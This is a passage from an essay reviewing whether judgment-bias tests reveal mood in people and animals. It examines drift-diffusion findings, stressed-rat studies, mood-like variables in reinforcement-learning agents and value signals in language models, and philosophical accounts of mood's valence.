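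Davidson and colleagues found that people with higher anxiety scores had lower drift rates toward the optimistic response (p = 0.002). They had expected anxious and depressed people to have a start point closer to the pessimistic response, but none of the questionnaire scores improved the model of start points. Aylward and colleagues also found a lower drift rate in people with symptoms (p = 0.004) and no significant difference in start point. (They report t = −1.4 and p = 0.89 for the start point, which can't both be right, because that t would give a p-value of about 0.17.) Daniel-Watanabe and colleagues found lower drift rates in people with more depressive symptoms, but their simplified model places everyone's start point in the middle, so it could not detect differences in start point.

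The link to drift rate adds less than it seems to, because drift rate correlated so closely with the proportion of optimistic responses (0.96 in the study by Davidson and colleagues and above 0.98 in the study by Aylward and colleagues). When the start point is near the middle, the drift rate on ambiguous trials largely reflects which key people chose more often. Aylward and colleagues acknowledge this and rightly say that the useful extra information comes from the response times. The main finding is that anxious people chose the £4 key less often without the change in relative speed that a different start point would cause. Davidson and colleagues had not planned this part of their analysis in advance.

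The term "drift rate" also suggests that people collect evidence from the cue, but an almost upright patch gives hardly any evidence for either side. If the tally still drifts toward one response, something else must be causing it, which could be an expectation, the appeal of the larger reward or a tendency to see the patch in a certain way.

### Can a prior change the drift rate?

Aylward and colleagues infer from the unchanged start point that people with symptoms had not learned a different prior, though they say this needs more research. If a prior can affect only the start point, the human studies are evidence against the view that mood works as a prior.

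The reply is that a prior should matter more during a long decision if some cues are harder than others. Suppose half of all shapes are clear, so that 90% of glimpses point to the right answer, and half are so blurred that glimpses are no better than coin tosses. An animal that starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of prey doesn't know which kind of shape it is watching. If its first two glimpses both suggest a predator, the odds of prey fall to about even. If it has instead had ten glimpses, four suggesting prey and six a predator, the predator glimpses again lead by two. But such mixed results make it likely that the shape is blurred and the glimpses mean little, so the odds of prey are still about 3.8 to 1.

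When an animal doesn't know in advance how clear a cue will be, it should rely more on its prior beliefs the longer it watches without reaching a decision. In a model that holds the drift rate constant within each trial, this growing influence could appear as a change in drift rate. Judgment-bias tests meet this condition because they mix clear and ambiguous cues, and people don't know which they will get.

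Hanks and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2011 after studying monkeys that judged the direction of moving dots when one direction was more common. *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* describes their recordings from 52 neurons in the parietal cortex of two monkeys. *Prior and Present Evidence* refers to the same idea, that prior probability acts as a bias signal that grows during the decision.

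There is some evidence that this happens in people. Puri, Hinder and Heathcote (2023), in *What mechanisms mediate prior probability effects on rapid-choice decision-making?*, explain that researchers have usually assumed a prior affects only how much evidence each response needs, but that it might also affect how fast evidence accumulates. Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024), in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, combined brain recordings with a drift-diffusion model and concluded that the prior changed the drift rate rather than the start point.

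Other evidence supports the original objection. In *Perceptual bias is reduced with longer reaction times during visual discrimination* (Dekel and Sagi, 2020), people relied much less on learned priors when they took longer to respond. This is expected if the prior affects only the start point, because random noise has more time to obscure the start point's effect. Priors may work differently in different tasks, so not finding a start-point effect weakens the case for a lower prior in anxious people but doesn't rule it out.

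The drift rate can't identify a prior either, because rewards affect it too. *Frontal eye field and caudate neurons make different contributions* reports that when monkeys expected a larger reward for one answer, both their drift rate and the relative heights of their thresholds changed, so their preference for that answer was partly a bias in drift rate. If anxious or depressed people care less about the difference between winning £4 and £1, we would expect a lower drift rate toward the £4 key even if their expectations are normal.

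Researchers could learn more from the existing data by comparing fast and slow decisions. If anxious people begin with a less favorable start point, the gap between them and other people should be largest in fast decisions and shrink in slower ones. If their prior gains influence over time, the gap should grow in slower decisions. If their drift rate differs by a constant amount, the gap should stay about the same. Because effects in the general population are small, this test would need a very large sample or a comparison between patients and people without symptoms. To separate priors from the appeal of the reward, experimenters would still have to vary base rates or ask people to estimate probabilities.

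### Stressed rats

Hales, Robinson and Houghton (2016), in *Diffusion Modelling Reveals the Decision Making Processes Underlying Negative Judgement Bias*, describe the animal task on which the £4 and £1 version is based. Rats learned to press one lever at a tone that meant four food pellets and another lever at a tone that meant one pellet. The experimenters then tested them with tones halfway between the two. Half an hour before testing, some rats received a drug that causes anxiety. In another experiment, rats lived alone and spent 15 minutes a day in a restraint tube, five days a week, for three weeks.

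Both treatments made the rats less likely to press the four-pellet lever at the ambiguous tone. Hales and colleagues attribute this to the rats interpreting the tone more negatively, anticipating the large reward less, and anticipating the small one more. They based this explanation on how the drift rate and the distances from the start point to the two thresholds varied together. The reduced anticipation of the large reward is closer to the expected effect of a prior than anything in the human results. However, a rat that had lost interest in extra food might also need more evidence before pressing the four-pellet lever.

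Davidson and colleagues' finding about drift rate only partly matches the one in rats, although they describe the two as consistent. According to Aylward and colleagues, the drug lowered the rats' drift rate, but long-term stress did not. Both treatments moved the thresholds further apart, so the rats needed more evidence before making either choice. In people, Davidson and colleagues found only a marginal link between depression and more widely separated thresholds (p = 0.045), and Aylward and colleagues found no significant difference.

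Moving the thresholds further apart also can't explain pessimism by itself. It gives any existing drift more time to take effect, so an animal whose drift is toward the smaller reward will choose it more often. But someone whose drift is toward the larger reward, like the average participant in the study by Davidson and colleagues, will become more optimistic. If the drift rate is zero and the start point is in the middle, choices will stay evenly divided however far apart the thresholds are.

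The rat samples were also very small. Only ten rats met the accuracy requirements for the drug comparison, and only five stressed rats and five controls were left after exclusions. Neville and colleagues describe later work by the same group in which antidepressants made rats more optimistic, some by changing the start point and others by changing the drift rate. If treatments presumed to have the same effect on mood change different parts of the decision, no single parameter can measure mood.

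Brief stress had less effect than lasting stress in both rats and people. Restraining rats once for 15 minutes didn't significantly change their choices. In a second experiment by Aylward and colleagues, 47 people without symptoms did the task knowing they might get an electric shock at any moment. They rated their anxiety at 4.9 out of 10, compared with 1.6 when they were safe, but the decrease in optimistic responses was not significant (p = 0.06) and their drift rate didn't detectably change. They always did this version after the ordinary one, so familiarity with the task may have reduced the effect. The results fit the idea that a state must last a while before it affects how an animal interprets ambiguous cues. But the anxiety-inducing drug changed the rats' choices within half an hour, so duration can't be the only factor.

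## Mood variables and value estimates in artificial learning agents

Researchers have to infer from an animal's choices and response times which part of a decision its mood has changed. But a programmer can inspect every quantity an artificial learning agent stores, so we can check, part by part, whether ordinary agents already contain anything like the moods in these models.

### Matching the models to the parts of an agent

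An agent in reinforcement learning moves between states, which are the situations it can tell apart, and chooses an action in each. Its value estimate for a state covers all the reward it expects from then on, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. After each step the agent calculates the temporal-difference error:

error = reward + γ × estimate for the new state − estimate for the old state

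Suppose a cleaning robot values the hallway at 5 and the kitchen at 10, and γ is 0.9. If it moves from the hallway to the kitchen and receives no reward on the way, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = +4. The error is positive because the robot's prospects have improved. With a learning rate of 0.5, it raises its estimate for the hallway to 7.

Each quantity that researchers have proposed as mood has a rough counterpart in such an agent:

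| Quantity in the models of mood | Closest part of a learning agent |
|---|---|
| Prior expectation of reward | Value estimates, including the ones the agent starts with |
| A single surprise | Temporal-difference error |
| Long-run level of reward | Average reward per step |
| Sum of recent advantages | The advantages that adjust the agent's choices |

Value estimates differ from a general prior because the agent has a separate one for each state or action. If the robot finds the kitchen unusually rewarding, it doesn't expect more from the garage. Programmers often set the initial estimates too high so that the agent will try everything. This is more like general optimism, but it fades separately for each action as the agent tries it, and good luck elsewhere never restores it. Agents that use neural networks are a partial exception because they compute all their estimates from shared parameters,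 so learning about the kitchen may change the estimate for a pantry that looks similar. This transfer depends on resemblance, whereas a mood should also affect judgments unrelated to its cause.

A temporal-difference error is much like a surprise in the happiness equation, but a standard agent discards each error after using it to correct a value estimate. It also discards each advantage after using it to make an action more or less likely. The momentum that engineers add to learning does persist, but as a separate value for each parameter rather than a single number.

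Average reward is the best candidate for a single variable that affects everything. Some agents keep a running average of reward per step and subtract it from every reward they receive. Subtracting this average does not change the ranking of two options that take equally long. A higher average makes an agent less likely to choose slow options, but does not raise the agent's reward estimates for ambiguous ones.

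### A small agent with a mood

To give an agent a mood, a programmer has to add a variable that changes with every surprise and affects every choice. The agent below visits unconnected places and decides whether to enter each one. Staying out is worth 0.

```
V = starting estimate for each place
mood = 0

for each visit:
    if V[place] + 0.5 × mood > 0:
        enter and receive reward
        error = reward − V[place]
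        V[place] = V[place] + 0.5 × error
    else:
        stay out
        error = 0
    mood = mood + 0.4 × (error − mood)
```

Suppose the agent starts with estimates of 2 for an orchard, −0.5 for a cave and 1 for a pond, and visits them in that order. The orchard gives 6 and the cave gives −9.

| Step | Estimate | Mood on arrival | Estimate + 0.5 × mood | Choice | Error | New estimate | New mood |
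|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Orchard | 2 | 0 | 2 | Enter | +4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2. Cave | −0.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | Enter | −8.5 | −4.75 | −2.44 |
| 3. Pond | 1 | −2.44 | −0.22 | Stay out | 0 | 1 | −1.46 |

Without the mood variable, the agent would stay out of the cave and enter the pond. Its good luck in the orchard leads it into the cave, and its bad experience in the cave keeps it away from the pond, although its estimate for the pond never changes. As with the fruit trees, the mood variable helps only if rewards in different places are connected.

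The programmer also had to decide which option mood should favor. Adding the same bonus to the value of staying out too would cancel the effect. The programmer therefore built in the link between good mood and optimistic choice, so this agent can't provide evidence for it.

### Letting the effects of mood evolve

Anagnou, Polani and Salge (2025), in *Normative Feeling*, left that decision to simulated evolution. Their simulation begins with 100 agents that share a food supply. Each agent's mood responds to eight signals, including hunger, recent energy gain, the sight of others being punished and a meaningless signal that serves as a control:

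new mood = (old mood + α × weighted sum of signals) × β

amount the agent tries to eat = usual bite + w × mood

Here α sets how strongly the signals affect mood, and β sets how much of the mood remains after each step. With an old mood of 0.5, a weighted sum of 1, α = 0.4 and β = 0.9, the new mood is 0.81. An agent with a usual bite of 0.6 will then try to eat about 1.0 if w is 0.5, but only about 0.2 if w is −0.5. Mood also changes how much an agent lets others eat before it punishes them. All the weights start at random values. Agents that gather enough energy reproduce, and their offspring inherit the weights with occasional mutations.

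When the agents could only compete for food, they evolved to eat more when they were losing energy. Their populations grew while food was plentiful, then collapsed. When they could punish one another for eating too much, they evolved to eat less when they were losing energy, since the loss might be a punishment. Some of these populations avoided collapse.

Nothing in the simulation determines which end of the mood scale is good, because reversing the sign of every weight into and out of mood would leave the agents' behavior unchanged. Anagnou and colleagues call a mood good if gaining energy pushes the agent toward it. By that definition, a bad mood makes agents greedier in one environment and more restrained in the other, so an observer who saw only how much they ate couldn't tell which mood they were in. The model differs from the running average of prediction errors that inspired it, because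 its agents respond to how much energy they have gained or lost, regardless of what they expected.

A single variable can also affect how an agent explores. In *Tracking Emotions*, Schillaci, Ciria and Lara (2020) simulated a robot learning to direct its camera. The robot tracks whether its predictions of what it will see are improving overall, and this trend determines how much randomness it adds to its movements. The design resembles the theory that valence follows how quickly predictions improve, and it doesn't involve reward.

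### Why reward itself can't be happiness

Researchers have linked emotion to reinforcement learning since at least 1982, when Bozinovski treated the total reward an agent expects from an action as an emotion. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, reviewed 52 papers. Some agents derived emotions from bodily needs or novelty, and others from value estimates, temporal-difference errors, average reward or reward itself. One agent's fear of a place, for example, was the worst value it had recorded there. Several systems came closer to modelling mood by comparing the average reward over a short period with the average over a longer one. Moerland and colleagues found that many papers didn't fully explain how emotions were calculated, which makes the results difficult to replicate.

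Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a reason not to equate happiness with reward. Adding the same number to every reward doesn't change what an agent should do, so choosing between rewards of −9 and −7 is the same problem as choosing between 1 and 3. If happiness were reward, an agent facing the first choice would be miserable and an agent facing the second would be happy, although their problems have the same structure.

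Temporal-difference errors pass this test once the agent has adjusted its estimates. Adding c to every reward eventually raises every estimate by c / (1 − γ). If c is 10 and γ is 0.9, the estimates rise by 100. The reward then adds 10 to the error, the new state's estimate adds 0.9 × 100 = 90, and the old state's estimate subtracts 100, so the error stays the same.

Value estimates fail the test because adding a constant to every reward raises them. The ratio of short-run to long-run average reward also fails. If the averages are 6 and 5, the ratio is 1.2, but adding 100 to every reward reduces it to about 1.01. The difference between the two averages and an action's advantage both pass because the constant doesn't change them. The argument is therefore a good reason to reject the idea that happiness is reward, but it doesn't favor the temporal-difference error over these two quantities.

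It also has exceptions, because the constant matters if an agent can end its task. A robot that receives −1 at every step should finish quickly, while one that receives +1 should take as long as it can. Daswani and Leike avoid this problem by considering agents that continue forever. One could also object that two agents may have reason to make the same choices even though one is worse off, as when two people have identical options but one has a permanent headache.

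### Payout and good news

Daswani and Leike define an agent's happiness at each step as its temporal-difference error, calculated from its own estimates. They split this into two parts:

happiness = (reward − expected reward) + γ × (new estimate of future reward − the estimate it expected to have)

They call the first part payout and the second good news. In their example, Mary is on a plane and gets a free drink just before she hears that the engines have failed. Suppose the unexpected drink is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the announcement lowers her estimate of the future from 100 to 20. The payout is +1 and the news contributes 0.9 × (20 − 100) = −72, so her happiness is −71. If she had been sure that the plane would crash, her estimate would already have been about 20, and the drink would have left her slightly happy.

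An agent can be happy because it was lucky or because it had expected too little. Luck averages out, and learning corrects the low expectations, so an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero.

More pessimism does not always make an agent happier, as a counterexample from Daswani and Leike shows. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or accept a single reward of −1 to reach a place that gives a reward of 2 at every step. If it starts out slightly pessimistic about moving, it never moves, and its happiness stays at zero. If it starts out slightly optimistic, it has one bad step, with an error of about −1, followed by an error of about +2. In their example, γ is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, so each later error is 5% smaller than the last, and the positive errors take about 14 steps to shrink by half.

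They also conclude that Q-learning, a common method, can make agents unhappy. A Q-learning agent estimates the reward it would get by always taking the best action, even while it is still experimenting with others. Suppose the best action gives a reward of 10, another gives 0, and the agent tries the other one 10% of the time. It values the state at 10 but receives an average of 9, so its average happiness is −1. However, the error Q-learning uses compares the reward with the estimate for the chosen action. Once the agent has learned the reward for each action, this error is always zero. The agent is unhappy only if we instead compare the reward with the value of the state.

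Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from 17,658 players of the phone game that Rutledge and colleagues had used. A discounted sum of errors accounted for a median of 41% of the variation in a player's happiness, compared with 47% for the happiness equation and 46% for a discounted sum of rewards. They call the result inconclusive. The expected reward in the game was close to zero, so errors and rewards were nearly the same.

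### Emotions as temporal-difference errors

In *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, Broekens (2018) makes the broader claim that all emotions are manifestations of temporal-difference error processing. Joy corresponds to a positive error and distress to a negative one. Hope and fear correspond to errors that arise when an individual imagines what might happen, so they require a model of how the world responds to actions. Disappointment and relief arise when events correct an earlier hope or fear. To illustrate how fear depends on imagination, Broekens describes his wife holding on to his six-year-old son, who looked into a ravine without fear because, unlike her, he couldn't imagine himself falling.

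His argument rests on three similarities between emotions and temporal-difference errors. Both arise when something changes for better or worse, both alter future behavior, and both help an individual do well in the long run. The theory also explains why pleasure in a repeated reward fades, and why someone who has just won half a million feels different from someone who had a million and has just lost half of it. In simulations, agents walking along a cliff had more "fear", meaning larger anticipated negative errors, when they were closer to the edge, imagined more possible futures or assumed they had less control over their steps.

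These similarities make the error a useful model of some emotional reactions, but they don't show that emotions and errors are the same thing. Broekens excludes rage, sexual desire and surprise from what he calls emotions proper, partly because they don't evaluate events in the way his definition requires. His claim about "all emotions" is therefore partly true by definition. A positive or negative number also isn't enough to distinguish anger from sadness. To explain anger and guilt, he has to add beliefs about who caused an event, which standard reinforcement learning doesn't include. He acknowledges that the theory doesn't yet explain emotional responses to music or humor.

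The theory leaves out mood, but Broekens tentatively suggests that mood could be the value estimate and emotions could be changes in it. Depressed people might then react less to sad events because their estimates are already low and can't fall much further. By the same reasoning, good events should affect them more, but Villano and Heller found the opposite in chemistry students.

Broekens adds that reinforcement-learning machines only simulate emotions, just as a simulation of the weather doesn't produce rain.

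### Value estimates used to train language models

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, but the model people use may not include a value estimator. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), which dominated early work on training models from human feedback, developers train a second network, called the critic, alongside the language model. As the language model writes an answer, the critic estimates how much reward the finished answer will earn. The training program uses these estimates to work out which tokens (words or parts of words) helped. After training, the language model can write without the critic.

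The critic may also have information that the language model lacks. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, gave the critic the correct answer and a worked solution when they trained a model on math problems. The critic's estimates were therefore not the model's own expectations, and they would also fail Daswani and Leike's requirement that an agent's happiness depend only on information available to the agent.

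Some current methods have no critic. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same question several times, and the training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. If one answer in four is correct and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0, the average is 0.25. The correct answer's advantage is 0.75, and each wrong answer's is −0.25. The standard version then divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If all four answers are correct, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them.

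The group average works somewhat like an expectation, but the program calculates it only after the model has finished answering, and it doesn't affect the baseline for the next question. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites an analysis in which GRPO implicitly computes a value-like quantity, but that analysis also concerns training. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that direct preference optimization, another method, has no separate reinforcement-learning phase.

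According to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, performed well. Interest in critics has since revived. Across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, while GRPO often caught up with or overtook it when each update used many. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes critics that reason in words before giving an estimate.

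Even when developers keep a critic, its estimates may not reflect how well an answer is going. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports that critics can distinguish one answer from another but fail to track changes in value within an answer. If the estimate hardly changes, the prediction errors will stay close to zero until the reward arrives, even if the model makes a serious mistake halfway through.

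### Value signals in a running model

A language model might compute something like a value estimate while it answers a question. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be correct. The probe worked about as well when they gave it less than 1% of the neurons in a layer, and they call these "value neurons". Its predictions were only moderately accurate before the model began to write. By the end of the answer, in most tests, it scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one at least 80% of the time.

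Xu and colleagues also looked for what they call "dopamine neurons", which track temporal-difference errors. To measure the errors, they had the model repeatedly complete an answer from points before and after each paragraph. If 30% of the completions were correct before a paragraph and 80% were correct after it, the paragraph had an error of +0.5 (with no discounting). The activity of a small group of neurons predicted these errors. In one example, a neuron's activity rose when the model found a key step, and in another, it fell when the model made a logical mistake.

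To test whether the value neurons mattered, the researchers set the top 1% in one early layer to zero. Accuracy on a set of math problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, but it was 77.0% when they did the same to randomly chosen neurons. Factual recall hardly changed. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. The size of the drop is also a reason to think these neurons may well be doing something besides estimating value, since a model shouldn't need an estimate of its chance of success to solve a problem unless it uses that estimate to guide its reasoning.

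A mood has to carry over to unrelated judgments, so even a genuine estimate of success on one problem would not be a mood. Experimenters could test for such carryover by giving a model a series of math problems that it mostly solves or mostly fails, then an unrelated ambiguous choice in the same conversation. A change in the choice wouldn't be enough to show a mood, because the earlier problems would still be in the text the model was processing and could influence the choice directly. They would also need to find an internal signal that changed with success and failure, persisted into the new task and altered the choice when manipulated.

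## Whether an optimistic choice shows positive valence

Nobody can look up an animal's mood in the way a programmer can inspect a variable, so researchers infer it from choices. Suppose pigs in a pen with straw treat an ambiguous tone as the food tone more often than pigs in a bare pen do. To conclude that straw improves their mood, a researcher has to accept something like this argument:

1. A mood's valence consists in, or reliably goes with, a general expectation of reward over threat.
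2. That expectation biases choices at ambiguous cues.
3. Nothing else about the straw caused the difference in choices.
4. So the pigs with straw are in a more positive mood.

The conclusion is only comparative, and both groups of pigs could be miserable. As Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues point out in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, nobody knows where the neutral point between good and bad moods lies.

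### When valence and expectation come apart

Suppose a bookmaker has taken too many bets on a strong favorite. She will lose £10,000 if it wins and gain £5,000 if it doesn't, and she thinks it has an 80% chance of winning. She therefore expects to lose 0.8 × £10,000 − 0.2 × £5,000 = £7,000. But she has lost money before, and she is in good spirits.

One can reply that a mood is a general expectation, while hers concerns a single race, and she may expect the rest of the year to go well. This seems right, but if a pessimistic belief about one race isn't a bad mood, then a pessimistic response to one kind of tone isn't enough to show a bad mood either.

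Suppose she also expects a bad year for her business, her health and her football team, and is still cheerful. If such a person is possible, valence can't be the same thing as a general expectation. A defender could say that the relevant expectation is the one her brain uses in snap judgments, which may be more optimistic than the one she would write down. But then researchers need to measure that expectation separately from both her mood and her choices, because otherwise no case could count against the claim.

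A depressed person may also make a seemingly optimistic choice because he thinks he has little to lose. Suppose a depressed man thinks a bet has a 30% chance of paying off. He values a win at 3 and a loss at only −1, because he thinks his life can hardly get worse. The bet is worth 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.2 to him, so he takes it. His cheerful sister gives the same bet a 60% chance and also values a win at 3, but she values a loss at −5. The bet is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2 to her, so she declines. A judgment-bias test would classify him as the optimist, although his mood and expectations are both low. The case is consistent with a link between mood and expectation, but it shows that his choice is not enough to infer his expectation, because giving little weight to a loss can lead to the same choice as thinking a win is likely.

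The starving animal that approaches a possible predator because it has little to lose fits the same pattern. *Bad feelings, best explanations* (Turner, 2024) defends the theory that low mood exists to limit effort when circumstances are poor. The animal may be in such a mood and still go out to feed because its hunger is stronger. Its approach would then reflect its strongest motive, hunger, rather than its mood.

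### Three ways to connect them

Valence and expectation could go together because they are the same thing, because expectation causes valence, or because something else causes both. Clark and colleagues (2018) come close to equating them in *What is mood?*, which proposes that moods act as "hyperpriors", or high-level prior expectations, although these concern uncertainty rather than the amount of reward.

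Mendl and Paul write instead that predictions of reward cause positive affect. As evidence, they point out that animals will work for a cue that only predicts another cue, which in turn predicts food. The cue nearer the food must therefore be rewarding in itself. This is good evidence that specific predictions can have value for an animal, but it doesn't show that a general expectation produces a mood.

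If a third factor causes both, they merely accompany each other. A good night's sleep, for example, might improve a person's mood and separately make them more hopeful. Experimenters could in principle tell these possibilities apart by changing one of the two and watching the other:

| Connection | If only the expectation is raised directly | If valence is improved by another route |
|---|---|---|
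| They are the same | Valence must improve | Expectation must rise |
| Expectation causes valence | Valence improves unless something cancels the effect | Expectation need not change |
| Something else causes both | Valence need not change | Expectation need not change |

Valence and expectations may affect each other. In Mendl and Paul's scheme, mood also acts as a prior, so improving valence would raise expectations even if the two were distinct. Timing might help show whether they are, because a cause should change before its effect.

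How far one can trust the inference from optimistic choice to positive valence depends on how expectation and valence are related. If they are the same thing, evidence of one is evidence of the other. If expectation is only one cause of valence, a rat might expect good food and still be in a bad state because of a toothache. If the two occur together only because they usually share a cause, the inference is safe only when that cause is present. An experimenter who raises a rat's expectations by making food more common in the test may have bypassed that cause.

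### Do moods represent anything?

Some philosophers think that moods represent how likely good or bad events are. Price (2006), in *Affect Without Object*, describes Annie, who comes home irritable and snaps at her colleague Bill for phoning about work. Her anger is about Bill's call, but on Price's account her irritability represents that people are more likely than usual to offend her in the near future. An apprehensive mood likewise represents that a threat is more likely than usual. Price calls these moods states of vigilance because they make a person quicker to notice an offense or a danger and readier to respond.

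Price's argument relies on a theory of what it takes for a state to represent a condition. The mechanism that produces the state must have the function of preparing a response to that condition. The state must also have carried information about the condition on the past occasions that explain why the mechanism survived, meaning that the condition was more probable when the state was present. Moods can meet this standard without being accurate very often. If Annie is irritable only because she has drunk too much coffee, her mood misrepresents how people are likely to treat her, and Price allows that most moods may be mistaken.

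Price's account makes moods much like the priors in the decision models, but it doesn't explain their valence. A weather forecast can represent a storm as likely without having negative valence. On Price's account, the signal that sets off a mood is also purely descriptive. An apprehensive person is ready to flee but has no urge to, unlike someone who wakes in the night in a panic about nothing in particular. If apprehension is a forecast of danger, we still need to know how it differs from the bookmaker's calm forecast of a loss.

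Turner (2025) argues in *What's Low Mood All About?* that low mood represents good events as less likely on average than bad ones and also carries a command to limit the use of resources. The command explains why low mood affects what people do as well as what they expect. But the command doesn't fully explain valence either, because an animal resting after a large meal is also saving resources and doesn't seem to be in a bad state.

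In *Towards a computational theory of mood*, Sizer (2000) identifies moods with processes in the mind's functional architecture, the basic machinery that handles thoughts whatever they are about. Her dissertation, *A Theory of Moods and Their Place in Our Science of Mind* (2000), describes moods as biases in processes such as memory and attention. On this view, moods seem to be about nothing in particular because they don't represent anything. *‘Fearish’ Moods* also rejects the idea that moods have objects, and builds an alternative to Price's theory from some of her insights.

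If Sizer is right, a judgment-bias test could detect a mood without detecting an expectation, because a change in attention or memory would be enough to change the choice. We would still need to know what makes one bias positive and another negative. Sizer can't easily give the natural answer, that a good mood favors thoughts of good outcomes, because she holds that moods affect thoughts independently of their content. She could say that the brain marks memories as good or bad and that moods act on the marks, but then the marks would explain valence and the mood would only select among them.

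McGuire's *Mood as More Than a Monitor of Energy* describes Wong's extension of Sizer's theory, in which mood tracks how much energy an individual has relative to the demands of its surroundings. On this view, a tired animal's caution might show its mood but not how much reward or threat it expects.

Price's and Sizer's views differ less in their predictions than they seem to. Price suggests that Annie's irritability could lower the amount of evidence she needs before she takes offense, or it could draw her attention to Bill's thoughtlessness and away from the urgency of his problem. In the first case, the mood works like a prior and gives her some reason to be angry, while in the second it only causes her anger without justifying it. According to *The puzzle of mood rationality*, philosophers usually take the second view, that moods influence thought but provide no reasons. Experimenters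 could look for the difference by telling people how common good outcomes are. Reliable information of this kind should change a prior, but a bias in attention could easily persist.

### Pessimists who don't choose pessimistically

If general expectations drive choices when cues are ambiguous, people who say they expect the worst should make fewer optimistic responses. Davidson and colleagues tested this by giving their 516 participants the Revised Life Orientation Test, a standard questionnaire that measures general optimism and pessimism. Pessimism scores did not significantly predict responses to the ambiguous patches (p = 0.295), although more pessimistic people were more anxious and depressed, and both anxiety and depression did predict responses. They cite a recent study by Armbruster-Genç and colleagues that also found no significant correlation between this questionnaire and responses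 in a judgment-bias test.

With 516 people, the study had about an 84% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.13 in either direction, so a strong link is unlikely but a very weak one is still possible. The effects of anxiety and depression were tiny. The difference between the significant result for anxiety and the nonsignificant one for pessimism could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that anxiety is the better predictor.

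Even so, the result is some evidence against equating mood with a general expectation. If low mood affects choices by making people expect the worst, a direct measure of what they expect should predict their choices at least as well as a measure of how anxious they have been. The best reply is that the questionnaire measures a lasting trait, while the prior behind a quick choice reflects recent experience, so a lifelong pessimist who has had a good fortnight may choose optimistically. Experimenters could check this by asking people how they expect the next few days to go, across several parts of their lives, and testing whether the answers predict their choices better than the questionnaire does.

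Davidson and colleagues wonder whether researchers should call these responses "positively biased" and "negatively biased" rather than "optimistic" and "pessimistic". They worry especially that the usual words may suggest humanlike attitudes in animals. They also point out that if mood only weakly affects the choices of people, who can report how they feel, then animals' choices can support only limited conclusions. They recommend combining judgment bias tests with physiological measures and observations of other behavior.

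### Other causes of the same choice

Nematipour, Bračić and Krohs (2022), in *Cognitive bias in animal behavior science*, distinguish two ways a sign of emotion can mislead. It may fail to show which emotion an animal has. Stress hormones, for example, rise during both fear and excited anticipation. It may also appear without any emotion, as when a change in metabolism raises the heart rate. They think judgment bias distinguishes good states from bad ones better than hormones do, but it can still appear without any emotion.

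Differences in optimistic choice could also come from differences in hunger or learning. Experimenters usually give no reward after ambiguous cues, and animals can learn this. Suppose two rats first expect 1 pellet from an ambiguous tone, but one has a learning rate of 0.3 and the other 0.1. After five unrewarded tones, the fast learner expects 0.7⁵, or about 0.17 pellets, and the slow learner expects 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the fast learner will look more pessimistic. If better housing helps animals learn faster, it could therefore make them look worse off. Comparing only the first response to each ambiguous cue would reduce this problem, but it would leave very little data per animal.

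An animal may also respond to an "ambiguous" cue as something new. Nematipour and colleagues describe an experiment that used a glockenspiel note and a dog-training clicker as the training cues and a squeaky dog toy as the ambiguous cue. It isn't clear that animals hear the squeak as falling between the other two sounds, so their responses may depend on how they react to unfamiliar things. For the same reason, more exploratory animals may respond differently when the ambiguous cue is a new location.

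The animal may instead mistake the middle cue for one of the training cues. If a rat confidently takes the middle tone for the food tone on half of the trials and for the noise tone on the other half, its average response will be halfway between its responses to the two training tones, even though it never weighed one possibility against the other. Nematipour and colleagues consider such mistakes the simplest explanation unless there is evidence of something more complex. They suggest that an animal that represents a cue as ambiguous should hesitate when it first encounters the cue. To make mistakes less likely, they propose test trials that combine the positive and negative cues.

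This worry weakens the inference less than hunger or learning does. Fear may make a rat more likely to mistake a middle tone for the noise tone. The choice would then still be a sign of the rat's state, even though the rat made no calculation about uncertain outcomes.

A more serious difficulty is that researchers interpret the same result in different ways. If animals respond more pessimistically after a stressful treatment, researchers may conclude that the test works, assuming the treatment caused a bad mood, or that the treatment caused a bad mood, assuming the test works. If the animals become more optimistic instead, Nematipour and colleagues say that the result has no definite interpretation without more information. To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need independent evidence that a treatment is bad for the animals, such as how hard they will work to escape it.

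### Would the bias carry over to another task?

Unlike a belief about one cue, a mood should affect many unrelated judgments. Paul and Mendl describe a definition of emotion whose four basic features are valence, persistence, scalability (the state can be stronger or weaker) and generalization. Researchers could test for generalization by training rats on two unrelated tasks. In one, tones might signal food or a puff of air, and in the other, smells might signal a companion or a bright light.

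Suppose all the rats start with a prior of 0.5 for the good outcome in both tasks. The experimenters teach some of them that tones now lead to air puffs more often, which lowers their prior for tones to 0.3 but should leave their prior for smells at 0.5. Other rats get damp bedding, which is unrelated to either task. If damp bedding lowers the prior in both tasks, a single general state explains this better than two separate beliefs that happened to change together.

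Other general states could also affect behavior across tasks. A sluggish rat will do less in every task, so the optimistic response should require movement in one task and keeping still in the other. Sluggishness would then look like pessimism in the first and optimism in the second. Using companionship as one of the rewards guards against an effect of hunger. But a rat that has become more averse to all bad outcomes would behave as if its prior had fallen in both tasks, so at least one further task should involve no punishment or loss.

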